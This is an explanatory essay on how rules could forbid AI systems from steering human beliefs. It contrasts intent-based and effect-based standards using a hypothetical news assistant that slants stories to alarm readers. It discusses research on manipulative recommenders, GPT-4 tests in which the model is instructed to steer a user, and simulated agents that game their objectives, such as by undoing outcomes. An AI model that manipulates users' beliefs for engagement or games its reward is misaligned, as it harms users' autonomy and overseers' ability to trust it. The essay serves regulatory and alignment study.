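# Intent-based and effect-based standards for prohibiting AI steering of human beliefs

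## What a rule against steering beliefs would forbid

Steering is an AI system's influence on what people believe, whether the system argues, selects and orders information, or leaves something out. Hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day, in chat assistants, on social media and in customer service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that much of this influence is harmless or even useful. A rule against steering would have to single out the harmful influence. The test could be what the system or its makers were trying to do, or what happened to people's beliefs.

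Each morning, a hypothetical news assistant chooses ten of a hundred stories to show its readers. Eight of the hundred are about crime, so a random ten would include fewer than one crime story on average, but the assistant usually includes four. After some months, its readers worry more about crime. The assistant has told them nothing false and has never claimed that crime is rising. Whether it has broken a rule against steering depends on how the rule is worded.

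An *intent-based standard* forbids a system, or those who build or run it, from acting in order to change people's beliefs. An *effect-based standard* is breached if people's beliefs differ by more than a set amount from what they would have been under a stated baseline, such as no AI or a neutral AI.

The *belief shift* is the distance between the two sets of beliefs. Suppose readers rate their worry about crime at 58 out of 100 and would have rated it at 50 without the assistant. The belief shift is eight points, so if the limit is five, the operator has broken the rule, regardless of anyone's intent. An inspector who applies the intent-based standard doesn't need these numbers but has to find out why the assistant keeps choosing crime stories. That requires a definition of what it means for software to aim at something.

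Television offers a close parallel to this invented example. In *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, Mastrorocco and Minale (2018) studied the staggered introduction of digital television in Italy, which reduced some viewers' exposure to channels that report heavily on crime. Concern about crime fell among those viewers, mainly among people aged 50 and over. According to a summary of the study from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, crime rates are falling in many Western countries while citizens often believe they are rising.

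Software that ranks items can also change people's priorities. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of the social network X to keep to one type of feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been reading posts in date order, switching to the algorithmic feed made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The result is only a rough guide to the news assistant's effects, since posts on X are not all true and the measure combines crime with other topics.

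Many experiments have tested AI systems that argue with people directly, and Bengio and colleagues report that these systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans. In one experiment with trivia questions, conversations with an AI system moved people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) cites more recent work in which AI models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants. Systematic evidence from outside the laboratory is still limited, and Bengio and colleagues list the role of systems that distribute content, as the news assistant does, among the gaps in research.

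### Four cases

Aim and effect can come apart in both directions. In the table, "shifted" means shifted by more than the limit.

| Case | The news assistant | Intent-based standard | Effect-based standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed and shifted | The operator favours crime stories to make readers more worried, and their worry rises | Breach | Breach |
| Aimed, not shifted | The operator does the same, but readers get most of their news elsewhere and their worry stays where it was | Breach | No breach |
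| Shifted, not aimed | The assistant picks whatever readers are likely to open, crime stories do well, and worry rises | No breach | Breach |
| Neither | The picks follow the mix of the hundred items, and worry stays where it was | No breach | No breach |

The standards differ on the two middle rows. The case for caring about failed attempts rests on Akbulut and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm. On their view, manipulation always does process harm, because it works against a person's ability to deliberate. The EU's AI Act is mainly concerned with outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change is bad for the person. This distinction is close to the one between aim and effect but not identical, because they measure process harm by counting manipulative cues in what a model writes, without looking for an intention behind them.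 Their experiments, with 10,101 participants, suggest that the cases in the middle rows occur in practice, because how often a model used such cues did not consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs or behaviour.

People disagree more about whether a rule should forbid shifts in belief that nobody intended. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes calling an AI statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from the beliefs they would endorse if they had all the available relevant information and enough time to think. This definition does not refer to mental states. He argues that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". His test is narrower than a limit on all large shifts, because it allows statements that move people towards their considered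 beliefs.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), however, warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a definition without intent covers too much. A system that tries actions at random may once influence someone in a covert and harmful way, and it seems odd to call such an apparent accident manipulation. The objection is weaker for the news assistant, which repeats its choice every morning for months, though a regular pattern does not amount to an aim. If the assistant has learned that worried readers come back more often, their worry has become a means of bringing them back. Under some formal definitions of intent, the case would then move from the third row to the first.

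### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and curation

Everyday language has several words for influence, and a rule built on the wrong one would miss the assistant altogether.

*Persuasion* can mean any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour, but it is more useful to reserve the word for giving people facts and reasons and leaving them to judge. An assistant does this when it shows a reader the burglary figures for her district and argues that she should fit better locks. *Manipulation* bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, as when the assistant holds back crime stories until late evening because it has learned that the reader is then alone and nervous. *Deception* deliberately causes a false belief, as when the assistant shows a report of a ten-year-old robbery without its date so that the reader thinks it happened last night. *Curation* is choosing, ordering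 or leaving out information, each item of which may be true. The assistant does this when it fills four of its ten places with crime stories.

People can use curation to persuade, manipulate, or deceive, or with no thought of anyone's beliefs. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who talks about real, recent crashes to keep another person off a plane. In Tarsney's example, which is closer to the assistant's situation, a news channel reports one crime after another by members of one group but never says that the group commits more crime than others.

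What counts as manipulation is disputed. Carroll and colleagues think it probably has to be covert, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points to nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss and which most people would still call manipulative.

A case in Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023) shows that whether something counts as manipulation can depend on the speaker's aim. Anna is discussing abortion with Bob and withholds certain true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. Breakey regards this as manipulation, although everything Anna says is true and she sincerely believes her own thesis. He thinks the charge no longer fits if she leaves out the same facts only to keep red herrings out of the discussion, though Bob may end up with the same beliefs in both cases.

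Breakey also excuses speakers who omit things for lack of room, but only up to a point, because anyone who speaks at length or repeatedly will eventually have a chance to mention them. An assistant with ten places to fill every day has had many such chances.

### Why bans on falsehood or pressure do not reach the assistant

A ban on false statements, the simplest rule, would still let a system steer beliefs by choosing which true statements to present. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten items from a hundred, ignoring order, and if all hundred are true, the ban permits every one. One suggested remedy is to let users question the system, for example by asking whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. Tarsney considers this useful but insufficient. Many people never get the chance to ask or don't think to, and someone reading a morning news digest has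 little reason to. A capable system might also discourage the right questions, or answer them misleadingly without an outright falsehood.

A ban on pressure tactics would not cover the assistant either. Philosophers who understand manipulation as pressure are thinking of cases like emotional blackmail, in which the target suffers for refusing, but the assistant's readers lose nothing by ignoring it. The assistant also doesn't bypass their reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. They read the stories and draw a fairly sensible conclusion from a lopsided sample.

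Of the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, the closest fit treats manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, the trick can be getting someone to focus too much on something that matters less for the choice at hand. That describes the readers rather well, but it still requires someone who attempts the trick. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that this account misses manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour, with no intention behind it or only an opaque one.

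### Why "no influence" cannot be the rule

A ban on all influence might cover an assistant that narrower bans miss, but it would also forbid useful answers, because information that changes nobody's beliefs is of little use. A reader who learns from the assistant that the trains are on strike has gained a new belief. Carroll and colleagues point out that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that some systems have no other purpose, such as software that puts mathematics exercises in the best order for a pupil, which would be pointless if it left the pupil's beliefs unchanged.

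An effect-based standard therefore has to allow some influence on beliefs, up to a limit, and measure it against a baseline in which people still learn the news somehow. An intent-based standard has a similar but less obvious problem. Taken literally, it would forbid the assistant to report the strike, because the assistant reports it so that the reader will know about it. A workable version has to exempt some aims. It might allow influence that people have asked for, or forbid only attempts to push beliefs in a direction chosen in advance.

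Without such exemptions, a rule against steering beliefs would forbid some persuasion that may be beneficial. In one experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to reduce participants' belief in a conspiracy theory that mattered to them. According to Bengio and colleagues, who call this arguably beneficial persuasion, belief among the 2,190 participants fell by 16.5 percentage points after three rounds of conversation, and the effect was still there two months later. This persuasion breaches both standards, which puts it in the top row of the table. Permitting it would require a further condition, such as the truth of the new belief or the person's consent. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation would in any case curtail some beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI.

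Some selection is likewise unavoidable, since the assistant has to leave out ninety items a day, but that does not make every selection acceptable. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice appears that make one option more likely, have argued that choosing a frame deliberately is not manipulative when some frame is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The comparison supports an intent-based standard. An effect-based standard would treat an accidental push the same way, because the rival would still have missed his interview.

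### Three tests

How well either standard would work depends on its performance in three respects: evasion by curation, auditability and side effects.

*Evasion by curation* means technically complying with a standard while still shifting beliefs by selecting and ordering true information. Under an intent-based standard, an operator who wants to worry readers can give an innocent reason for almost any selection, such as newsworthiness or reader interest. Under an effect-based standard the reason is irrelevant, but the operator may keep the shift in beliefs just below the limit or dispute the baseline used to measure it.

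*Auditability* concerns whether an outside inspector can establish a breach when nobody can determine the system's reasons from its design or code. *ASSERT* (2026), a measurement procedure for audits of generative AI, leaves intention out of its working definition of deception because "intent is not identified from the transcript". It checks for claims that contradict or go beyond the evidence available to the auditor. The news assistant would pass because evidence supports every item.

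Effects on readers are observable in principle. Tarsney would measure them by comparing people's beliefs before exposure to a system, after exposure, and after they have properly studied the question, but he estimates this would take thousands of hours for a single model.

*Side effects* are belief shifts that played no part in the system's reasons for acting. According to Bengio and colleagues, several studies have found that AI products optimised for user engagement can reinforce harmful beliefs, without any sign that the developers wanted this. An intent-based standard permits such shifts, however large, while an effect-based standard prohibits them, along with shifts that no one could have foreseen and some that leave people better informed. For example, if the assistant's readers had underestimated crime, months of accurate crime stories might bring their worry closer to the facts, but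 the operator would still be in breach.

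## What it means for an AI to aim at changing a belief

When the news assistant gives four of its ten slots to crime stories, the aim behind that choice could be the developer's, the deployer's or the system's own. The developer trained the model. The deployer, here the publisher that runs the assistant, wrote its instructions and decided what counts as success. The system may have learned to pursue a goal that neither company intended.

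The developer, the publisher and the assistant can have different aims. A publisher that wants a tougher mayor might tell the assistant to favour crime stories, and the developer might never hear of it. Another publisher might ask only that readers come back, and the assistant might learn that worried readers do. In the second case, an inspector could read every email at both companies and find no one who wanted readers to worry.

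Even an openly admitted aim is hard to connect to its results. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, has said that its makers asked themselves how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, considers the link between such an intention and the influence on any one user tenuous and probably opaque. A rule based only on people's aims will often be inadequate, but a rule that also covers the system's aim needs a test that applies to software. Carroll and colleagues find it useful to speak of a system's intent, but stress that they are making no claim about its mind and that designers remain responsible for its safety.

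### Direct and oblique intent

In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob has *direct intent* towards the insurance money because he acts in order to get it. He has only *oblique intent*, which Ward and colleagues call indirect, towards the destruction of the car, because he foresees it as a near-certain result but doesn't want it.

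English criminal law accepts oblique intent in murder cases. According to E-lawresources' *Mens rea*, a guide for law students, the Court of Appeal held in 1986 that jurors may infer intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realized this. The House of Lords later kept the test with minor changes.

Suppose a publisher favours crime stories because readers find them useful, but knows from its own surveys that the stories will make readers more worried, and regrets this. A standard limited to direct intent permits this. If the standard also covers oblique intent, which means foreseeing a result as virtually certain without aiming at it, the publisher is in breach. The intent-based standard then covers some cases that otherwise only an effect-based standard would, though still not shifts in belief that nobody foresaw. Virtual certainty is also awkward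 to apply to an audience, since a publisher with a million readers can be sure that some will become more worried without being sure that any particular reader will. Lawmakers would have to decide which kind of certainty matters.

The words "in order to" in the intent-based standard point to direct intent, and the formal definitions below mostly try to capture that.

### When an outcome is a reason for acting

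Ward and colleagues define an agent as having intended an outcome of its action if a different action would have been just as good for the agent had the same outcome been guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

Suppose the news assistant is trained to choose the selection of stories with the highest score. A balanced selection scores 8 points for usefulness and alarms nobody. A slanted selection, heavy on crime, scores only 7 for usefulness, but it alarms readers, which adds 3 points because alarmed readers return. The assistant chooses the slanted selection, by 10 points to 8. To test whether it intended the alarm, suppose instead that readers would become alarmed whichever selection they saw. The balanced selection would then score 11 points and the assistant would have no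 reason to slant the news, so it intended the alarm in the original case.

If the slanted selection instead earned 9 points for usefulness and alarm were worth nothing, the assistant would still choose it, by 9 to 8. Readers would receive the same ten stories and become just as alarmed. But guaranteeing alarm under the balanced selection would leave that selection's score at 8, and the assistant would still choose the slanted one, so the alarm is a side effect and not a reason for the choice.

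| What alarm is worth | Balanced selection | Slanted selection | Balanced selection with alarm guaranteed | Verdict on the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Intended |
| Nothing | 8 | 9 | 8 | Side effect |

Someone who saw only the stories and the readers' reactions could not tell the two cases apart.

In the first case, the publisher might object that it wanted return visits and had no interest in alarm for its own sake. That defence fails under this definition, which counts the means to an end as intended along with the end. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. If it must buy beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off to succeed, it intends all these steps. An assistant that has learned to bring readers back by worrying them intends their worry in the same sense.

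Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when, out of nervousness, he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An agent can also intend an effect it fails to produce. If the assistant slants its selection because it mistakenly expects this to alarm readers, it intended the alarm even though none followed.

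The simple definition fails when an agent acts for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues imagine someone who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but who would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. Similarly, suppose the slanted news selection earns 7 points for usefulness, 2 for alarm and 2 because readers share crime stories with friends, for a total of 11, while the balanced selection earns 8. Guaranteeing either the alarm or the sharing would bring the balanced selection only to 10, so neither outcome would count as intended on its own. Guaranteeing both would bring it to 12, which is more than the slanted selection earns.

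Under the refined definition, therefore, an outcome is intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together would make the alternative just as good. The set must contain nothing superfluous, because otherwise it could include any by-product of the choice, such as the newsletter that the charity sends to its donors whether they want it or not.

A second refinement deals with chance. On some mornings, everyone in the city has already heard about a murder, and readers will be alarmed whichever stories they see. The assistant cannot intend the alarm on those mornings, because its choice makes no difference. Ward and colleagues therefore judge intention separately for each way that chance events could turn out. They prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world.

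### Compared with what?

Ward and colleagues took much of this from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). That paper models an agent with probabilities for how the world works and a utility for each possible outcome. Under its definition, the agent intends to affect something, such as a patient's survival, if some other action would be at least as good were that thing guaranteed to turn out as it would under the chosen action.

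Someone can intend to affect something without intending the outcome that results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung because nothing else could save him, but the patient dies in the operation. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend his death. A rule against steering could prohibit either kind of intention. A ban on intending to affect readers' worry would cover attempts to calm them or frighten them, while a ban on intending to increase their worry would cover only attempts to frighten them.

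Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, as Ward and colleagues summarize it, an agent that intends to affect something intends a particular result only if that result is possible and the best one available to the agent. Ward and colleagues show that this goes wrong for a video recommender that is rewarded for viewing time. The best result for the recommender is that a user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but which the recommender can't influence. The older definition implies that the recommender intends the viewing that happens while users are asleep, but not the viewing that its addictive videos cause. The newer definition reverses both conclusions.

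Both papers judge an action against a set of alternatives, and the choice of alternatives can change the verdict. Suppose sharing is worth 3 points to the news assistant and alarm only 1, so that the slanted selection scores 7 + 3 + 1 = 11. Guaranteeing the sharing is enough to raise the balanced selection's score to 11 as well. The sharing then counts as the whole reason for the slant, and the alarm counts as unintended even though it raised the score. A publisher accused of frightening its readers could use this result to argue that it didn't intend to.

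Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner met the same problem with a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics. He funds a programme that supports five schools and four clinics rather than one that supports two schools and five clinics. If the five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second programme, so he appears to intend only the schools. The problem disappears if we compare his choice with doing nothing. The same remedy works for the assistant. If sending no news scores 0, usefulness, sharing and alarm are all needed to make up the 11 points, so the alarm counts as intended again.

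Comparing an action with doing nothing can also miss an aim. In another of their examples, a bystander saves one person when he could have saved two, because saving two would have ruined his new shoes. Compared with doing nothing, he seems to intend only the rescue. His concern for the shoes shows up when we compare what he did with the rescue he was morally expected to make. Similarly, suppose the assistant leaves out a news report that burglaries have fallen, because reassured readers would visit less often. Readers are no more worried than if they had received no news, so we have to compare the assistant's selection with one that includes the report to see its aim of keeping them worried.

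A regulator could require both comparisons and treat the alarm as intended if either one shows it. It should not let the publisher choose between them. If the only alternative is a duller selection with just as much crime in it, guaranteeing alarm changes nothing, and the regulator would miss the aim. An intent-based standard therefore needs a stated alternative for much the same reason that an effect-based standard needs a stated baseline.

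### Control incentives

The definitions so far require knowing what the system values and believes. A weaker question is whether the system has a *control incentive* over a person's beliefs, meaning that it can raise its own score by changing them.

Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A control incentive is possible only if a path runs from the system's action, through the belief, to the reward. In the first version of the example, the choice of stories affects readers' alarm, and alarm affects the score. In the second, alarm doesn't affect the score, so there is no such path.

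Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path. If the diagram is right and contains no such path, the assistant cannot intend to change the belief, so training that removes the path also removes the aim. The presence of a path shows only that the assistant would intend the change under some set of numbers, which may differ from the actual ones.

Even a strong incentive may have no influence on what a system does. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons, including limited data, too little training, and training that settles on another strategy. They want a notion of intent to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Incentives also don't account for every case of manipulation, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human-written text.

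A system's incentive to change beliefs also depends on the period over which its results are measured. An assistant trained only on whether readers open today's stories is not rewarded for making them worried next month, but one trained on total visits over a year is. Even a short horizon may not be enough to protect readers. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their recommenders, and that this process may push towards whatever raises long-term profit, even if each version is trained only to get the next click. The process of choosing between versions might then create an incentive to cause lasting worry, even though no single version has one.

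The diagrams are open to dispute. Whoever draws one has to decide whether a reader's beliefs and preferences are separate things, and Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may divide the world up differently from people. If the publisher's diagram combines beliefs and preferences in a single box labelled "reader interest", it no longer shows the path through belief, even though the assistant and its effects are the same.

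### Judging the aim from behaviour

Nobody can look up what most AI systems value or believe, so Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates a steady pattern from a fluke. Ward and colleagues quote the phrase "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" and object that its meaning is unclear. Carroll and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on when a system counts as planning.

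Ward and colleagues' behavioural version of their definition can be read as a test of the "as if". The investigator fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. For the news assistant, the investigator would give it readers who are already alarmed and will stay so. If it returns to a balanced selection, it had been slanting the news to alarm them. If it carries on, alarming them was not a sufficient reason on its own, though it might still have been one of several. A thorough investigator would also have to fix combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues admit is infeasible in practice.

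Experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game, illustrate the behavioural test. Researchers trained a game-playing system on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the system ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level. By this test, it had not been running right in order to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many different places did change course, so it counts as intending to get the coin.

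The behavioural test agrees with the original definition when the system chooses the best action in every altered situation and changes its action only if it gains by doing so. Few real systems meet these conditions exactly. The test itself is much more permissive, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Almost anything that adapts would count as having intentions, even a thermostat, because it stops heating when the room is already warm.

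### The GPT-4 tests of 2024

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. They asked it a question, then repeated the question with an added statement that some outcome had already happened, and checked whether the meaning of the answer changed.

In one test, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not attempt self-treatment. When the question mentioned that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

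In another, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". The model dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, and kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". A deployer's instruction can thus give a system what looks like an aim, both for the instructed result and for the steps towards it.

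In the last test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the added sentence named it, in which case it was in the same position as Louis with the pedestrian and did not intend to teach the user. Or it recognised the instructions all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In that case, GPT-4 may have intended to teach the user when it first translated them.

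These demonstrations used a handful of conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would behave the same way. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapted well enough for the test to apply approximately, but conclude that it is unclear how far language models meet the test's assumptions. They also note that small changes in wording can alter an answer for reasons unrelated to the model's aims.

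The C-4 problem would arise with the news assistant too. Telling it that readers are already alarmed about crime also tells it that they are interested in crime. It might then show more crime stories because they seem relevant, or fewer because they seem repetitive. Neither change would reveal whether it had been trying to alarm anyone.

### Does manipulation need an intention?

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. If it doesn't, a rule against manipulative steering need not depend on the AI's aims.

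Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, but people who discover that they have been manipulated feel "played", because they acted for reasons they could not see. On this account, manipulation requires someone who intends it. People know that moods and chance encounters affect their decisions without their noticing, but they don't expect someone to be secretly arranging things to produce a particular decision. Robert Noggle's theory also requires intention, since his manipulator is trying to get the victim to make a mistake.

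The main argument for keeping the requirement is that too much would count as manipulation without it. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a summary by Pepp, Sterken and two colleagues of their own paper, gives the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

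Pepp and colleagues still reject the requirement, because of a second example. An engineer at Instagram builds software to show people videos and advertisements that interest them. The software learns to pair videos calling for insurrection with advertisements for guns, because the combination holds the attention of both sympathisers and horrified viewers. The engineer never imagined this, and Pepp and colleagues doubt that the software has any intentions. Yet it is tempting to say that at least the horrified viewers have been manipulated.

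*Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (Cardiff University, 2024), another of Klenk's posts, gives a more ordinary example. Many companies show two versions of a web page to random groups of visitors and keep the one that sells more. Software can run the whole process, including the final choice. A designer who only wanted a good page may end up with one that exploits visitors.

A defender of the intention requirement can answer that these examples cover only human intentions. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, software can intend an outcome without having a mind, and the Instagram software may well qualify. The same answer weakens another of Klenk's arguments, that fraudsters rarely deceive for the sake of deceiving and mostly care about the money. A fraudster who needs the victim to believe a false story still intends that belief as a means, just as the coffee robot intends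 to get the beans.

Klenk's own proposal, the indifference view, defines manipulation by the function of the influence instead of the influencer's intention. It counts influence as manipulative if the influence serves some goal and the purpose of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain why that method was used. On this view, a recommender that uses whatever methods keep people watching is manipulative, regardless of what its designers wanted. A politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win votes is also manipulative.

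Under the indifference view, whether the news assistant's selection is manipulative depends on what its usefulness points measure. If they measure how well readers understand the news, the selection that scored 9 was chosen for the right kind of reason and isn't manipulative, even though it alarmed people. If they only count clicks, the selection is manipulative even when alarm earns no points. This view counts a wide range of behavior as manipulative, and Klenk accepts that he still has to explain what revealing reasons involves, find a way to test for it, and avoid condemning too much generative AI.

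Pepp and colleagues focus more on the influence itself. They call a feature of a system manipulative if it tends to influence people by bypassing their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why the feature is there. The stranger at dinner doesn't meet the second condition, because the effect on Daniel doesn't explain the stranger's looks. The Instagram software meets both conditions. Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm itself the manipulator, but they want the companies to take precautions before releasing it.

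The second condition largely replaces the requirement of intention. It is met when an effect on people explains what the system does, which is close to Ward and colleagues' test. The two approaches can still give different results for a system that no longer adapts. Suppose an automated test picks an alarming layout for the news assistant's front page because alarmed readers return, and the publisher then leaves the layout alone for years. The layout would stay the same if every reader were already alarmed, so by the behavioural test the page has no aim. On Pepp and colleagues' account, the layout could still be manipulative, because its effect on readers explains why it is there. Ward and colleagues' test can give the same result if the investigator applies it to the process that picked the layout, because that process would not have favoured the alarming version if readers had been certain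 to become alarmed under either one.

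## What it means to shift a belief relative to a counterfactual

An inspector applying an effect-based standard to the news assistant has to know what its readers would have believed otherwise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person has to answer "relative to what?"

As a formula, the belief shift is

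*Belief shift = E(belief with the AI system) − E(belief under the baseline)*

E stands for the expected value, here the average over everyone in the group and over chance events, such as which stories break that month. A regulator must also specify a question, a scale, a group of people and a date. Suppose the question is whether burglary has risen in the city over the past year, and readers answer with a probability from 0 to 100. If regular readers average 58 after six months with the assistant and would have averaged 52 without it, the shift is +6.

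The scale for measuring belief should be finer than yes or no. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people may hold a view more or less strongly after reading an AI system's answer without changing sides, and some move away from the system's position. A reader who goes from 55 to 90 on the burglary question would have answered "probably yes" both times.

### Groups and individual readers

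Nobody can observe the shift for a single reader. Suppose Maria uses the assistant for six months and ends at 58. We can't rerun those months without the assistant, and taking it away afterwards wouldn't show where she would have ended, because she would still remember the stories. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, in which we observe only one of each person's two outcomes.

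No one can observe what a reader who used the assistant would have believed without it, but an experiment can estimate the assistant's average effect. The average difference between two outcomes equals the difference between their averages, and those averages can come from different people. If an experimenter randomly assigns readers to use the assistant or not, the average belief of those without it can be used to estimate what the others would have believed on average. A regulator can therefore show that the assistant moved its readers' beliefs by six points on average without being able to show that it changed any particular reader's belief. That makes the effect-based standard better suited to a regulator's case against an operator than to one reader's claim for damages.

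The average can also hide large individual shifts. If the assistant moves half its readers up by 20 points and half down by 20, the average shift is zero, although every reader has moved by four times a five-point limit. If all of them would otherwise have been at 50, an inspector would notice that they now cluster at 30 and 70. But if half would have been at 40 and half at 60, and the assistant makes them change places, the overall distribution of answers is the same with or without the assistant. Only someone who had recorded where each reader started could detect the change.

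Kallus works out how far such records can help when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose half the readers would believe that burglary has risen if they used the assistant, and half would believe it if they didn't. The assistant may have changed nobody's mind, or it may have convinced all the doubters and turned all the believers into doubters. The share of readers it convinced could be anything from 0 to 50%, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

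Knowing more about the readers would narrow the range of possible values for the share the assistant convinced. Suppose half of them are over 50, and the assistant raises the share of believers from 50% to 70% in that half while lowering it from 50% to 30% among the rest. By Kallus's method, the assistant convinced between 10% and 40% of all readers. He proves that the exact share can't be determined unless, among people of each type, everyone gives the same answer under at least one of the two conditions. A limit on the average shift should therefore apply to every group that an inspector can tell apart, as well as to all readers together.

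### Choosing a baseline

Suppose readers' average belief about burglary was 50 when they started using the assistant and is 58 now. The table compares that 58 with four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Belief under the baseline | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' earlier belief | 50 | +8 |
| No AI | 52 | +6 |
| A neutral AI summary | 57 | +1 |
| Full information | 65 | −7 |

With a limit of five points, the operator breaks the rule under the first two baselines and complies under the third. Under the fourth, it breaks the rule because it moved readers too little. A fifth possible baseline, a random selection of stories, would make the measured shift depend on what the hundred stories are.

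**Earlier belief** is the easiest baseline to measure, since it takes only a survey before and after. Using it assumes that readers would otherwise have learned nothing between the surveys. In the example, two of the eight points would have come from neighbours and other news anyway. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues object that people change without being manipulated and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps them informed.

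This baseline can also reward interference. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) ran simulated agents that lost points for any departure from the starting state. One agent had to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying sushi to a customer. The agent knocked the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would have changed the starting state irreversibly. An assistant scored against what readers believed in January could likewise gain by hiding a real wave of burglaries from them.

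One possible baseline is what readers would believe without the AI assistant. This leaves out changes that would have happened anyway, but somebody has to decide what readers would do instead. They might buy a newspaper, switch to a rival's assistant or stop following the news. *Lecture II* (2024) raises the same difficulty about claims that platforms "amplify" certain posts. Compared with having no platform, a platform amplifies every post on it, just as a noticeboard amplifies everything pinned to it.

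Studies of social media often compare a platform with the same platform minus its personalised ranking. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used a comparison group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a reverse-chronological feed. But removing the ranking can change several things at once. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that X's algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so it differs from the chronological feed in content as well as order.

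It also matters whether the people used for comparison have never used the system or have stopped using it. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on changed people's political priorities, but switching it off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this partly to people continuing to follow conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. The two groups had originally chosen their own feeds, so they may also have differed in other ways. But an inspector who measured the news assistant's effect by taking it away from long-standing readers could find no shift even if there had been a large one. Readers who have never used such a system are a better comparison, as long as some can still be found.

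Like the first baseline, this one can create a bad incentive. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match that outcome. An assistant might similarly earn its reward for being useful by reporting the burglaries, then run soothing stories until readers were back at 52.

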